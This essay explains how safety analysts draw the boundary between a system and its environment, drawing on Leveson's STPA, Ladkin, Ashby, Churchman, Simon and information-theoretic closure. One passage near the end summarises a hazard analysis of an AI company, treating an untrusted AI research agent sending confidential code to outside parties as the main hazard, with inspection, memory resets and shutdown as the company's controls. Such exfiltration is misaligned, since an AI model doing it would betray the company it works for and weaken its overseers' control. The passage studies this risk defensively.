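# Open and Closed Systems in Accident Analysis: Who Draws the Boundary Between a System and Its Environment

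## Open systems, closed systems and the line between a system and its environment

Accident analysis is the part of safety engineering that deals with how harmful events come about. Investigators do it after accidents such as crashes and explosions, and designers do it for accidents that have not happened. In both cases, someone must first decide what the analysis is about. The *system* is the set of objects or variables that the analyst treats as one unit. The *environment* is what lies outside the system but affects it, or changes because of it, in ways that matter to the analyst. The *system boundary* divides the system from its environment, and it determines which causes the analyst examines in detail and which appear only as background conditions.

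A brake designer, an airline's safety department and a national aviation regulator could all study the same airliner landing at night on a wet runway in a crosswind, and each could reasonably draw the line between the system and its environment in a different place.

| Part of the landing | Brake designer | Airline | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, tyres, anti-skid computer | system | system | system |
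| Pilots | environment | system | system |
| Pilots' training and rosters | left out | system | system |
| Runway surface and drainage | environment | environment | system |
| Air traffic controller | left out | environment | system |
| Rain and crosswind | environment | environment | environment |
| Houses under the approach path | left out | environment | environment |
| The Moon | left out | left out | left out |

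All of these columns are correct. The brake designer can treat the pilots as part of the environment, as a source of pressure on the pedals. An airline has to include its pilots in the system because they are a large part of what it manages.

The Moon is in the table because its gravity acts on the aircraft during the landing. Ladkin's *Definitions and Terminology* defines a system as a collection of objects, with or without specified properties and relations of concern. The *world* contains every outside object that has any relation to the system, and the *environment* is the part of the world whose relations to the system are of concern. The Moon therefore belongs to the world of the landing but not to its environment. An analyst draws two boundaries, one around the system and another around the environment. A cause outside the system but inside the environment still appears in the analysis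 as a condition, while a cause outside the environment is left out.

Older definitions differ over whether a system's environment includes the things the system affects or only the things that affect it. In a widely used pair of definitions from 1956, A. D. Hall and R. E. Fagen defined a system, as quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, as "a set of objects together with relationships between the objects". Their definition of the environment includes both objects whose changes affect the system and objects that the system's behaviour changes. The management scientist Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, included only outside elements and their relevant properties that, when changed, can change the system's state. On that definition, the houses under an airport's approach path are not part of its environment, at least until residents complain about the noise and the airport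 moves the approach. Leaving out what the system affects seems wrong for safety work, because accidents often hurt people who had no influence on them.

According to Ackoff, what counts as the system and what counts as its environment depends on who is studying them. An architect may treat a house, with its heating, wiring and plumbing, as one system. A mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment, while for a social psychologist the house is the environment of a family. Ackoff considered systems and their environments objective, but also subjective because which elements belong to each depends on the researcher's interests. Other theorists went further. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, systems theorists since W. Ross Ashby's work of 1956 have tended to define systems through the distinctions people draw, rather than as entities with objective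 attributes.

### Loss, accident, hazard and risk

A *loss* is harm to something that stakeholders value. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines an *accident* in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. She means loss broadly. In one of her examples, a mission to an outer planet, the accidents include killing people on Earth and failing to collect the scientific data.

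Her definition of a *hazard* takes more care. A hazard is a condition of the system that will end in a loss if it coincides with certain worst-case conditions in the environment. She writes it almost as a sum:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

Suppose the airliner slides off the side of the runway. Leaving the paved area is one of the hazards that Leveson lists for air traffic control. The event is an accident if the aircraft breaks a wing in a ditch beside the runway, but an *incident* if there is only firm grass, nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. What counts as a hazard also depends on what the system is for. Leveson lists an aircraft getting too close to a fixed obstacle as a hazard, but has to make an exception for a safe point of touchdown on the assigned runway, because otherwise every landing would be a hazard.

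Pilots often use "hazard" for something outside the aircraft, such as a mountain in its path. Leveson treats the mountain as part of the environment and flying too close to it as the hazard. Ladkin allows both uses, defining a hazard as any phenomenon of the system, its environment or the two together that substantially raises risk. A thunderstorm over the airport can therefore be an environmental hazard. He also sees a problem with definitions that pair a system state with a plausible state of the environment. Taken literally, they make routine flight a hazard, because there is always a storm that an aircraft might fly into. Leveson avoids this by excluding any state the system must normally be in to do its job, so two aircraft in the air are a hazard only if they are closer together than the separation standard. This works, but it makes the definition depend on the system's purpose. Because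 a hazard in her sense is a state of the system, what counts as one also depends on where the boundary is drawn.

*Risk* is the term with the longest pedigree. Ladkin takes it from a paper that Abraham de Moivre gave the Royal Society in 1711, and defines it as the expected value of harm. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and harms h₁, h₂ and so on, the risk is

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

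Ladkin's example for a single person is the chance of dying on German roads, roughly 1 in 15,000 per year. An analyst who refuses to convert deaths into money can give the result as a list instead of one number, with separate entries for deaths, property and damaged ecosystems.

To define risk, Leveson first combines a hazard's severity with the likelihood that it occurs, which gives the hazard level. She then combines the hazard level with the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident and the length of exposure to it. According to Ladkin, engineering calculations of this kind usually approximate de Moivre's quantity, the expected value of harm, only under strong assumptions that events are independent, and those assumptions are often unrealistic. Leveson's approach also requires someone to draw a system boundary before stating a hazard level, whereas the expected value of harm is defined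 without one.

### Open and closed in physics

Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, distinguishes three kinds of system, while everyday speech distinguishes only open and closed ones. An *isolated* system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings, as would be true of soup in a perfect vacuum flask. A *closed* system, such as soup in a sealed tin on a stove, exchanges energy but no matter. An *open* system, such as soup in a pan without a lid, exchanges both.

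The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy carried the contrast from physics into the general study of systems, but he used the terms more loosely. *General System Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1968) first describes closed systems as those that physicists consider isolated from their environment, then later calls a system closed if no material enters or leaves it. The tin on the stove meets only the later definition. The difference matters for the second law of thermodynamics, the law he relies on most. He writes that in a closed system entropy, a measure of disorder, rises to a maximum and the process then stops at equilibrium. In the vocabulary that separates open, closed and isolated systems, this law applies to isolated systems.

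His purpose was to explain how living things avoid that end. The change in a system's entropy has two parts,

dS = dᵢS + dₑS

where dᵢS is the entropy that irreversible processes produce inside the system and dₑS is the entropy that crosses its boundary. The internal part is never negative. In an isolated system it is the only part, so order can only decay. An open system can have a negative dₑS, because it takes in material rich in usable energy, and an organism that eats can therefore hold its order steady or even increase it. What it reaches is a *steady state*, in which the whole keeps its composition while matter flows through, and von Bertalanffy insisted that this differs from equilibrium. A closed reservoir may hold a great deal of potential energy, but it cannot drive a motor. For that, water has to keep flowing.

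Von Bertalanffy also argued that the starting conditions of a closed system determine its final state, whereas an open system that reaches a steady state can arrive at the same one from different starting conditions. He called this property *equifinality*. For example, a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg or two fused eggs. The embryologist Hans Driesch had thought that only a soul-like factor could explain this. Von Bertalanffy replied that Driesch had applied the rules for closed systems to an open one.

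### Open and closed in systems theory

When other fields adopted the terms from physics, the exchange between a system and its environment could be one of information instead of matter. Von Bertalanffy gave the example of a supermarket door that opens when a customer's shadow falls on a photocell; the door receives information because a flow of energy stops. In control theory, as Leveson explains it, an open system has inputs from its environment and outputs to it, and feedback loops of information and control keep its parts in dynamic equilibrium. In the landing, a radio call reporting a stronger crosswind is such an input, and it may decide the outcome. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, could therefore include organisational and social components in open systems, and analyse Ontario's public water supply, including its government regulators, with the same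 method she applied to an aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment.

In the broad sense, a system is open when its behaviour depends on exchanges with its environment, and closed when the analyst treats its behaviour as determined by its own contents. Ackoff defines a closed system as one that has no environment, then explains this as a system "conceptualised so that it has no interaction with any element not contained within it". The definition could describe the system itself, but the explanation describes a way of thinking about it. Ackoff recognised this, and wrote that openness and closedness are properties both of systems and of our conceptualisations of them.

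"Closed" can describe a physical system or an analyst's model of it, and a system can be closed in one sense but not the other. A steel drum with a welded lid is physically closed, but if it is put beside a fire, an analyst whose model leaves out outside inputs will fail to predict that it bursts. The planets are one of von Bertalanffy's own examples of a closed system, although no wall surrounds them and the Sun radiates energy in every direction. Astronomers can model them as closed because the pull of other stars is too weak to upset the calculation.

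Ladkin's *What is System Safety?* describes a pressure tank with three inlets (for steam, a hydrocarbon and a catalyst), an outlet valve and two relief vents. The tank is physically an open system. To estimate how likely it is to rupture, an engineer may draw a fault tree, a diagram of how small faults combine into a large failure, and work up from the probabilities of the small faults. Where several faults must occur together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. This is valid only if the faults occur independently, which means, among other things, that no outside event can trigger two of them at once. The calculation therefore treats the tank as closed to any such event. Ladkin reports that the independence assumption is too often wrong. In some well-known cases, analysts concluded that a failure was unlikely to happen once in the lifetime of the universe, and then it started happening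 with dangerous regularity.

Much of the dispute about boundaries comes from confusing the physical fact of whether a system is open with the modelling decision to treat it as closed. A critic who says that no real plant is closed is right about the plant, but the engineer can agree without changing the calculation. A stronger criticism would be that a particular influence missing from the model is large enough to change the answer. People also make the opposite mistake of treating the physical fact as a choice. An analyst can leave the crosswind out of a model of a landing, but whether there was a crosswind is still a matter of fact.

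### What a system boundary is not

A system boundary need not be a physical barrier such as a fence, fuselage or containment wall. The airline's system in the table spreads over several cities, and the brake designer's boundary puts the pilots outside the system although they sit inside the aircraft. Von Bertalanffy thought that even the most solid-looking edges are misleading, since a stone is mostly empty space and an organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings. In his view all boundaries are ultimately dynamic, meaning that they lie in how things interact and not in a surface. Many physical barriers are also well inside the system boundary. Leveson notes that the O-ring in the space shuttle *Challenger* was meant to seal a small gap against hot gas. The O-ring was a part of the system and it failed physically, which a boundary cannot do, although an analyst can choose a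 boundary badly.

People also mistake the limit of safe operation for a system boundary, partly because the word "boundary" is used for both. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's work as movement within a space of possible ways to do the job. He described three "boundaries" around this space: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit beyond which performance is no longer safe. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the work towards the safety limit. Leveson describes a similar drift in her 2004 report, where a series of separate decisions and adaptations, none of them decisive, carries a system into a state in which almost any slight error can cause a major loss.

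Rasmussen's limit separates a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, while a system boundary separates what belongs to the system from what does not. An airliner that touches down too fast for a wet runway has crossed a limit of safe operation, but that does not change whether the analyst counted the runway, the rain or the pilots as part of the system.

Views differ on who draws the boundary between a system and its environment, and on what grounds. One view is that the boundary should follow what the designer or operator can control. Another is that some boundaries exist in the world, and an analyst can find or miss them. A third is that every boundary is a value judgement. Four questions test these views: whether moving the boundary changes the risk or only what counts as a hazard, where an accident investigation should stop, how a risk assessment should treat the environment, and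 whether the boundary of an agent (something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals) is a fact or a choice of description.

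## The view that the analyst draws the boundary by what can be controlled

On this view, systems have no natural boundaries, and an analyst draws one to suit a purpose. In safety work the purpose is to prevent losses, so it makes sense to put what the designer or operator can control inside the boundary and the rest outside. This rule is the *control criterion*. It combines two ideas with different origins: that the analyst is free to choose the boundary, and that control is the best basis for choosing it.

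### A list of variables

W. Ross Ashby stated the analyst's freedom to choose the system most bluntly. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he needed a method that would work equally well on clocks, chemical reactions and animals, so he imagined an experimenter who sees only a panel of dials, each showing one measurable quantity, or *variable*. For a grandfather clock, the variables might be the angle of the pendulum, the height of the driving weight and the reading of the minute hand. He defined a system as a list of such variables, "a list nominated by the experimenter", and insisted that the list is quite different from the real machine.

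Ashby argued that an experimenter has to select variables, because any real machine has infinitely many and no one could record them all. Someone who studies how a pendulum's swing depends on its length will ignore the chemical composition of the bob, the electrical conductivity of the string and the bacteria on the surface. This selection defines the system. In one experiment that Ashby describes, researchers bled dogs severely, put them on a standard diet, and recorded their body weight and the haemoglobin in their blood every week. The system consisted of those two variables and did not include the dog's liver.

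Ashby always held that the experimenter may choose which variables make up a system, but he added that a system is worth studying only if its variables belong together well enough to make its behaviour predictable.

Ashby's method involves control, but doesn't use it to decide which variables go on the list. The experimenter sets the variables to chosen starting values, holds some fixed, releases the others and records what happens. Nobody can set the weather, so an experimenter who wants to know how swallows react to a thunderstorm watches them until one comes. The storm can be on the list even though nobody can control it. An engineer who accepts everything Ashby says about lists still needs a reason to prefer one list to another.

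### Does it matter, and can anyone do anything about it?

In *The systems approach* (1968), C. West Churchman, a philosopher who worked on management problems, drew the boundary by asking whether something matters to his objectives and whether he can do anything about it. If it matters and he can do nothing about it, it is part of the environment. For an airline that wants its aircraft to land safely, rain is part of the environment because it matters and the airline cannot stop it. Pilot training also matters, but the airline can change it, so it belongs to the system.

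Ackoff defined the environment by its power to change the system's state, so an analyst can use his definition only after someone has picked a system. An analyst can ask Churchman's questions before that, but they make no sense without a person who has objectives and some power to act. In 1971 Churchman listed nine conditions for a purposeful system, which the Open University summarises in a course on systems. Among other things, the system must have an environment, a client whose interests it serves, and a decision maker who can change how well its parts perform. The client and the decision maker may be different people.

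Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped to found cognitive systems engineering, arranged nearly the same two questions as a table. Their unit of analysis is the *joint cognitive system*, which means a human and a machine considered together instead of as two things that interact. The boundary of such a system depends on its purpose, according to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, and the analyst should make it explicit. For each candidate, Hollnagel and Woods would have the analyst ask whether it matters to the system's function and whether the system can control it. For the airline in the wet-runway landing, the answers might look like this:

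| | The airline can control it | The airline cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **It matters to a safe landing** | inside the system: pilots, brakes | in the environment: rain, crosswind |
| **It does not matter to a safe landing** | optional: the cabin menu | left out altogether: the Moon |

In Churchman's distinction, control determines only which side of the boundary a relevant item falls on. Relevant items that can be controlled belong to the system, and the rest belong to its environment, which engineers still have to consider. People sometimes object that the control criterion lets engineers ignore whatever they cannot control, but this confuses the environment with things that are both uncontrollable and irrelevant.

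### The engineering version

The first step of Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), includes this rule. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then models who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out why they might happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that "A system is an abstraction conceived by the analyst". For engineering purposes, they recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over, because safety engineering aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, and no one can do that where they have no control.

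Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone may depend on how close the nearest city is and which way the wind is blowing. The engineers cannot control the wind and may not be able to control where the city is, but they can control whether the plant releases anything. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are environmental conditions, which the analyst assumes to be at their worst. Leveson and Thomas say that this difference in control is the main reason for distinguishing hazards from losses. A loss can depend on things that no designer controls, so a list of losses alone would give the designer nothing definite to work on.

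Ladkin (1998) calls the same rule the *boundary assumption* and presents it as one characteristic way of fixing the boundaries of systems that people build for a purpose. At an airport, for example, staff can clear debris, water or snow from a runway and send traffic elsewhere until they have finished. They can do little or nothing about the weather but wait when it is bad. The boundary assumption therefore makes the condition of the runway part of the system, but not the weather. In Ladkin's view, an airport manager who waited for snow on the runway to melt would be inept or short of money.

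Ladkin also uses the assumption to distinguish two kinds of state that he argues call for different engineering. If an aircraft is flying lower than the surrounding peaks, whether it hits one depends largely on where the mountains are. Nobody can move them, so the best policy is never to get into that state. If the aircraft is still above the peaks but has begun to descend too early, no arrangement of mountains makes a crash inevitable yet, because the aircraft would first have to descend further. Designers can add a warning or a procedure to prevent that. In Ladkin's view, engineers should avoid states in which bad luck outside the system is enough to cause an accident. Where an accident still requires a further step by the system itself, they should design against that step. To tell the two kinds of state apart, an analyst must already have decided which changes belong to the system and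 which to the environment.

One of the accidents in the handbook supports the rule. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow touched down softly and a little late in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which instead drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. Nobody could have changed the wind, but engineers could have changed the conditions under which the reversers deploy. Putting the wind in the environment and the switches in the system directs the analyst's effort to the part that could be changed.

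Pilots can respond to weather they cannot control. Ladkin describes how the flying community grades thunderstorms by severity, so pilots know to watch a Level 3 storm closely and to avoid anything at Level 4 or 5. The storm is part of the environment, while the grading scheme and the decision to turn away are part of the system.

### Drawing the boundary step by step

According to *Setting a Safety Boundary*, a practical guide for people who write safety cases (documented arguments that something is safe enough), there is no prescribed method for deriving a boundary, and analysts have to work it out for each new thing they study. The control criterion at least gives them a sequence of steps, which might go as follows for an airport that expects landings on a wet runway.

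1. **Name the losses.** Leveson and Thomas start with the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The airport's losses might be death or injury, damage to aircraft, and cancelled flights. None of these mentions a cause such as brake failure, and some of them may fall on people outside the boundary.
2. **Name whose control counts, and when.** Here it is the airport's operator, running an airport that already exists. The date matters because a company still planning the airport could choose which way the runway points, and so how often aircraft have to land across the wind.
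3. **Sort the items.** The runway surface and its drains matter and the operator can control them, so they go inside. The rain, the wind and the brakes of arriving aircraft matter just as much, but the operator has no control over them, so they are environment.
4. **Record the assumptions.** Leveson and Thomas want a record of any loss that the analysis deliberately excludes. The guide adds that the customer should agree to the boundary, and that the safety case should state the operating conditions that nobody has assessed. The airport's record might say that it assumes arriving aircraft have working brakes, and that it does not count noise as a loss.

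Analysts identify losses first because, if they began with control, they would tend to list only the harms that happen where control is easy. They might never consider the people in the city downwind of the reactor.

### Control comes in degrees

The rule's supporters concede that control is a matter of degree. Leveson and Thomas include the parts that designers have "some control" over, and Ladkin says people can control the runway "to some degree". If a very small degree is enough, there is no limit to what the boundary can include. Leveson and Thomas count interlocks and spare components as forms of control, but also maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance and the courts. A nuclear operator could lobby the local council to refuse permission for new houses nearby, and a low enough threshold would therefore put the city inside the system. If only complete control is enough,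 the pilots are outside the airline's system, since no employer controls its staff completely.

Some of this difficulty comes from sorting whole objects, whereas Ashby's list consists of variables. The depth of water on a runway depends on how fast the rain falls and how well the drains work, and the airport controls only the drains. Hollnagel and Lind describe the standard picture in control theory, in which a process has some inputs that someone can manipulate and others through which the environment disturbs it. The runway has both kinds, so the analyst can put the drains and the sweeping machines inside the boundary and the rainfall outside it, without deciding how far the airport controls "the runway".

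When a variable is only partly under control, the purpose of the analysis suggests how much control should count. In STPA, the analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum separation. A constraint is worth writing only if somebody can enforce it, so a reasonable test is whether the party in question could bring the variable back within stated limits when it leaves them. An airport can do this with standing water, and an airline can do it with a pilot whose training has lapsed. The airport cannot do it with the wind, since it can only stop landings and wait, and the nuclear operator that lobbies the council cannot do it with the size of the city.

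The test works in most cases but not all. In a cloudburst the sweepers cannot keep up, and the airport waits for the rain to ease just as it waits for the wind to drop. The runway's water depth would be inside the boundary in drizzle and outside it in a storm. An analyst can fix this by stating a rate of rainfall up to which the depth counts as controlled, but someone has to choose the rate. That is a problem for anyone who hoped the boundary would follow from facts about control alone, though it does not seem a serious one for people who already believe that analysts draw boundaries.

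### Whose control?

Ladkin writes about what "one" can control, and Leveson and Thomas about what "we" as engineers cannot, but neither pronoun identifies a particular person. Ladkin's runway is inside the boundary for the airport's manager, who can have it drained, but outside it for a brake designer, who cannot. Similarly, a reactor designer cannot choose the site of the city, though a planning authority perhaps can. The control criterion therefore gives the brake designer, the airline and the regulator three different boundaries for the same landing, and a critic could say that this disqualifies it as a rule.

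The best reply is that an analyst has to name the party for whom the boundary is drawn, and the rule then gives a fairly definite answer.

People go wrong when they compare verdicts without saying whose boundary each one assumes. *Setting a Safety Boundary* describes a 2005 case in which a hospital emergency room patient urgently needed medication from an automated dispensing unit. That day, the unit's safety interlocks were being switched back on after a software upgrade. The process triggered a message for every type of medicine, and the messages slowed the unit until it stopped. The only clue on the screen was that a printer was unavailable. Staff worked out what had happened, sent runners for the drugs, found others in the return bins beside the unit, and saved the patient.

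Afterwards the clinicians called the system unsafe because the patient had nearly died, while the hospital's managers praised it because the patient had survived. The clinicians were judging the machine without themselves, and the managers were judging the machine and the staff together. Neither group said whether the patient was part of the system. The managers' boundary fits the control criterion well, since they had bought the software and hired the staff. The clinicians' boundary does not fit the criterion when applied to them, because they had more control over their own actions than over the software, but it is the right one for the company that supplied the unit. Both verdicts can be correct, provided that the supplier hears the clinicians' verdict and is not reassured by the managers'.

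Even when the parties are named, their boundaries may leave gaps. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars brought a ferry service in Washington state to a standstill. To prevent theft, a local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device disabled the cars parked on the moving ferries, and nobody could drive them ashore until enough tow trucks had come. Ferries matter to the rental company and it cannot control them, so the control criterion would have put them in its environment, but apparently nobody there had thought of ferries. An analyst can apply the criterion only to items that somebody has already listed. The guide's advice to acknowledge the interfaces with neighbouring systems would have helped here, since ferries are a neighbouring system for a rental company on a coast full of islands.

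In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied a company that develops advanced AI and uses an AI agent, built on a large language model, to help with its own research. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, which might send confidential code out of the company. Mylius defines the system as the AI company, including the agent, the staff who use and check it, and the company's files. The internet, which the agent can reach through a browser, is outside the boundary.

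Mylius gives no reason for putting the boundary there, but applying Churchman's questions would give the same result. Stolen code could leave through the internet, so the internet matters, but the company cannot control it, and it therefore falls outside. The agent is a harder case. The study is about the chance that it will do what the company does not want, so the company's control over it is incomplete. Still, the company can inspect the agent's work, reset its memory and shut it down, which is enough to put it inside. The main hazard in the study is that the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities. Like the release from the nuclear plant, this is a hazard that the responsible party can try to prevent at its own boundary, whatever happens afterwards to what gets out.

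Naming the company settles the boundary but not whose losses count. All six losses Mylius lists are the company's own: its intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and capacity to operate. Mylius acknowledges that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, and mentions national security. In Churchman's terms, the company in this study is both the client and the decision maker. A government worried about stolen research could add a loss of its own to the list without moving the boundary, because the company would still be the party able to stop the agent.

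## The view that the world supplies some boundaries

The control criterion groups items by who controls them, regardless of whether they affect one another. An airport's drains and its radio mast go into the same system because one operator runs both, although nothing that happens in the drains affects the mast. People who think the world supplies some boundaries start from the interactions between items instead. They can agree that an analyst may draw a line anywhere, but they claim that some lines allow better predictions than others and that an analyst can be wrong about which ones do.

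### Rooms and cubicles

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a classic version of the argument in 1962. He imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and partitions that hardly insulate divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

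Simon described the flow of heat with a table of coefficients. Each entry is the rate at which heat passes between two cubicles for every degree of difference between them. For a building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each, the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
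| **B1** | 0 | 1 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

A2 and B1 share the wall between the rooms, and the zeros are for pairs of cubicles with no common wall. The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Simon called a system with this pattern *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees. The two in room A soon settle at about 20 and the two in room B at about 10, almost unaffected by the other room. From then on, one thermometer in each room is enough to track the temperatures, as heat leaks slowly through the shared wall and brings all four to 15. Simon generalized both stages. In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so it is roughly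 room B's average temperature that affects room A.

An analyst can call A1 and B2 a system, but nobody could predict its behavior for even a few minutes from its own thermometers. What happens to A1 depends almost entirely on A2, and what happens to B2 depends on B1, and both A2 and B1 are outside the system. Room A is a better choice, and it was better before anyone hung a thermometer in it. A boundary around room A works for a forecast of the next hour, but not for a forecast of next week.

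Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this pattern, but he thought it was common in nature, and that systems in which everything is linked about equally strongly to everything else are much rarer there. He argued that complex systems form far more quickly from smaller pieces that are already stable, so systems built this way are the ones that have had time to appear. The argument is about evolution and does not obviously cover oil refineries, but engineers also tend to build large machines out of smaller ones that they can test separately.

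Simon also illustrates the benefit of this separation with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can only try whole combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can find the settings one dial at a time, in about 500 attempts on average. An investigator looking for a fault benefits in much the same way from parts that can be checked one at a time.

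Organisations can be nearly decomposable too. Simon compared the boundaries between departments to the walls in his building, because most people at work deal mainly with a few superiors and subordinates. But he had to adjust his definition to allow for consumption, which has strong links to nearly every other part of an economy because consumers buy from most industries. A chemical plant's electricity supply is also strongly linked to nearly every other part of the plant, and its loss can be a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several components at once.

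Someone also has to choose what counts as "much more strongly". Simon set an upper limit, ε, on the entries outside the blocks, and he said that the number of systems that qualify depends on how good an approximation we insist on. The choice hardly matters in the invented building, where any limit from 1 up to just below 100 gives the same two rooms. Real interactions are not always so well separated. In Simon's chemical example, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10, but ionic bonds generally lie in between. A chemist who sets ε just below the strength of a covalent bond gets molecules as the parts, and a lower limit would give larger parts.

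### Surfaces and lines on maps

*Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) distinguishes boundaries that the world supplies from those that people create. A *bona fide* boundary follows a physical discontinuity or a change in some quality, such as material, texture or electric charge. The surface of a tennis ball is one example. A *fiat* boundary depends on a human decision or way of thinking. Examples include county lines, the borders of postal districts, and the line in an anatomical atlas between the upper and middle parts of the thigh bone.

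The edge of a runway, where the paving stops and the grass begins, is a bona fide boundary. The line in the sky where one air traffic controller hands an aircraft to the next is a fiat boundary, because the air is the same on both sides.

A fiat boundary need not be arbitrary. Smith and Varzi give the example of the North Sea, which has real shores but meets the Atlantic at a line that people chose. They point out that people usually base such choices on good reasons of topography, economics or military strategy, and that local conditions limit where a line can go. Fiat boundaries also have effects, since people kill each other over borders. The controllers' line has the milder effect of determining who talks to whom. Once everyone acts on it, controllers deal more with others on their own side than with those on the other, and an investigator who measured their phone calls would find a division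 like the wall between Simon's rooms.

A bona fide boundary is therefore not necessarily a better system boundary than a fiat one. The skin of an aircraft is clearly a bona fide boundary, but an analyst of the landing who drew the system boundary there would leave out the radio calls between the pilots and the controller. A boundary around a control sector and all the aircraft in it would be fiat, but for some purposes it would be much better.

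Smith and Varzi themselves raise a deeper difficulty, which recalls von Bertalanffy's remark about the stone. In physics, a solid's surface is rather like a smooth curve drawn through scattered points on a graph. From this perspective, they say, even the surfaces of solid bodies belong to the fiat world. That seems to leave very few bona fide boundaries among the things engineers deal with. Simon's approach handles this difficulty better, because the molecules of a tennis ball are bound to each other far more strongly than to the surrounding air, whether or not the ball has a sharp surface.

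Richardson and Lissack's *On the status of boundaries, both natural and organizational* accepts that there are no absolute boundaries within the world, but argues that boundaries differ in how long they last. A proton is expected to outlast the present age of the universe, while an eddy in turbulent water disappears almost at once. Most boundaries that people care about, including those of organisations, fall somewhere between. The most durable boundaries can safely be treated as real for most purposes. Richardson and Lissack draw a curve of how many boundaries have each degree of stability, but say that it has no theoretical or empirical basis. They also think that the boundaries an observer sees depend on scale and purpose, since it would be hard to tell two people apart at the level of quarks.

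Durability alone is probably a poor guide to where to draw the boundary in accident analysis. A power station's concrete wall will outlast every shift that works behind it, but the wall matters little to the analysis if the accident began with a misunderstanding between two of those shifts.

### Adding variables until the future is settled

Ashby requires that a system's variables make its behaviour predictable, and this requirement does not depend on physical surfaces. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes how to find a list of variables that meets it.

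Ashby's example is a pendulum. An experimenter who records only its angle will find that 3 degrees is sometimes followed by 5 and sometimes by 1, depending on which way the pendulum is swinging. Because the same state has two different successors, the list of variables is incomplete. Adding the mass of the bob does not help, but the experimenter can stop after adding the speed and direction of the swing, because angle and velocity together determine what comes next. Ashby considered some discoveries of missing variables to be major events in science. For example, rats on apparently identical diets behaved inconsistently until Gowland Hopkins recognised the importance of vitamins.

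The experimenter chooses which variables to test, but the world determines whether they pass, and in this sense it supplies the boundary. In an earlier paper, Ashby (1947) called systems that pass "absolute" and doubted that the word "organisation" had any real meaning for systems that fail.

A list that passes may not match any object we would recognise. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby describes a bird chasing a butterfly. Each responds to the other's movements, and both depend on the air, so a list sufficient to determine what happens next has to cover all three. The test also can't show when a list is too long. If the lists for a pendulum in Paris and a pendulum in Lima each pass, the combined list passes too, though nobody would gain anything by calling the two pendulums one system.

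### Informational closure

Outside the laboratory, few lists of variables fix their next state exactly. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost restated the idea in terms of probability in 2006. Their definition, as Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, report it, is that a system is *informationally closed* when

I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ) = 0

Here Sₜ is the state of the system at time t, Eₜ is the state of its environment at that time, and Sₜ₊₁ is the state of the system one step later. I is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is what we learn from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. The semicolon separates the two things, and the vertical bar means "given". The whole expression measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's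 next state when we already know the system's present state. If it is zero, looking outside the system does not improve the prediction.

The measure needs the condition after the bar, "given Sₜ", to detect some influences. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and the lamp is on half the time. Knowing only that someone has just pressed the button doesn't help us work out whether the lamp is now lit. If we also know that the lamp was off just before the press, we can conclude that it is now on. Without "given Sₜ", the button would appear irrelevant to the lamp.

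*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) says more plainly that a system is closed, loosely speaking, if we can describe it without reference to the environment it is part of. Closure can also be a matter of degree, because the expression can be close to zero without reaching it. The idea has spread to engineering, where Shadab (2023) proposes information-theoretic definitions of closed systems as a foundation for engineering intelligent systems. Researchers use related tools, including Markov blankets and measures of autonomy, to separate agents from their surroundings.

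Somebody has to propose a boundary before the formula can be applied, because its terms S and E already stand for a system and an environment. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use the formula to search for biological individuals without assuming in advance what they are. They begin with measurements of many variables over time, split the variables arbitrarily into system and environment, calculate the flow of information across the split, and then move variables from one side to the other.

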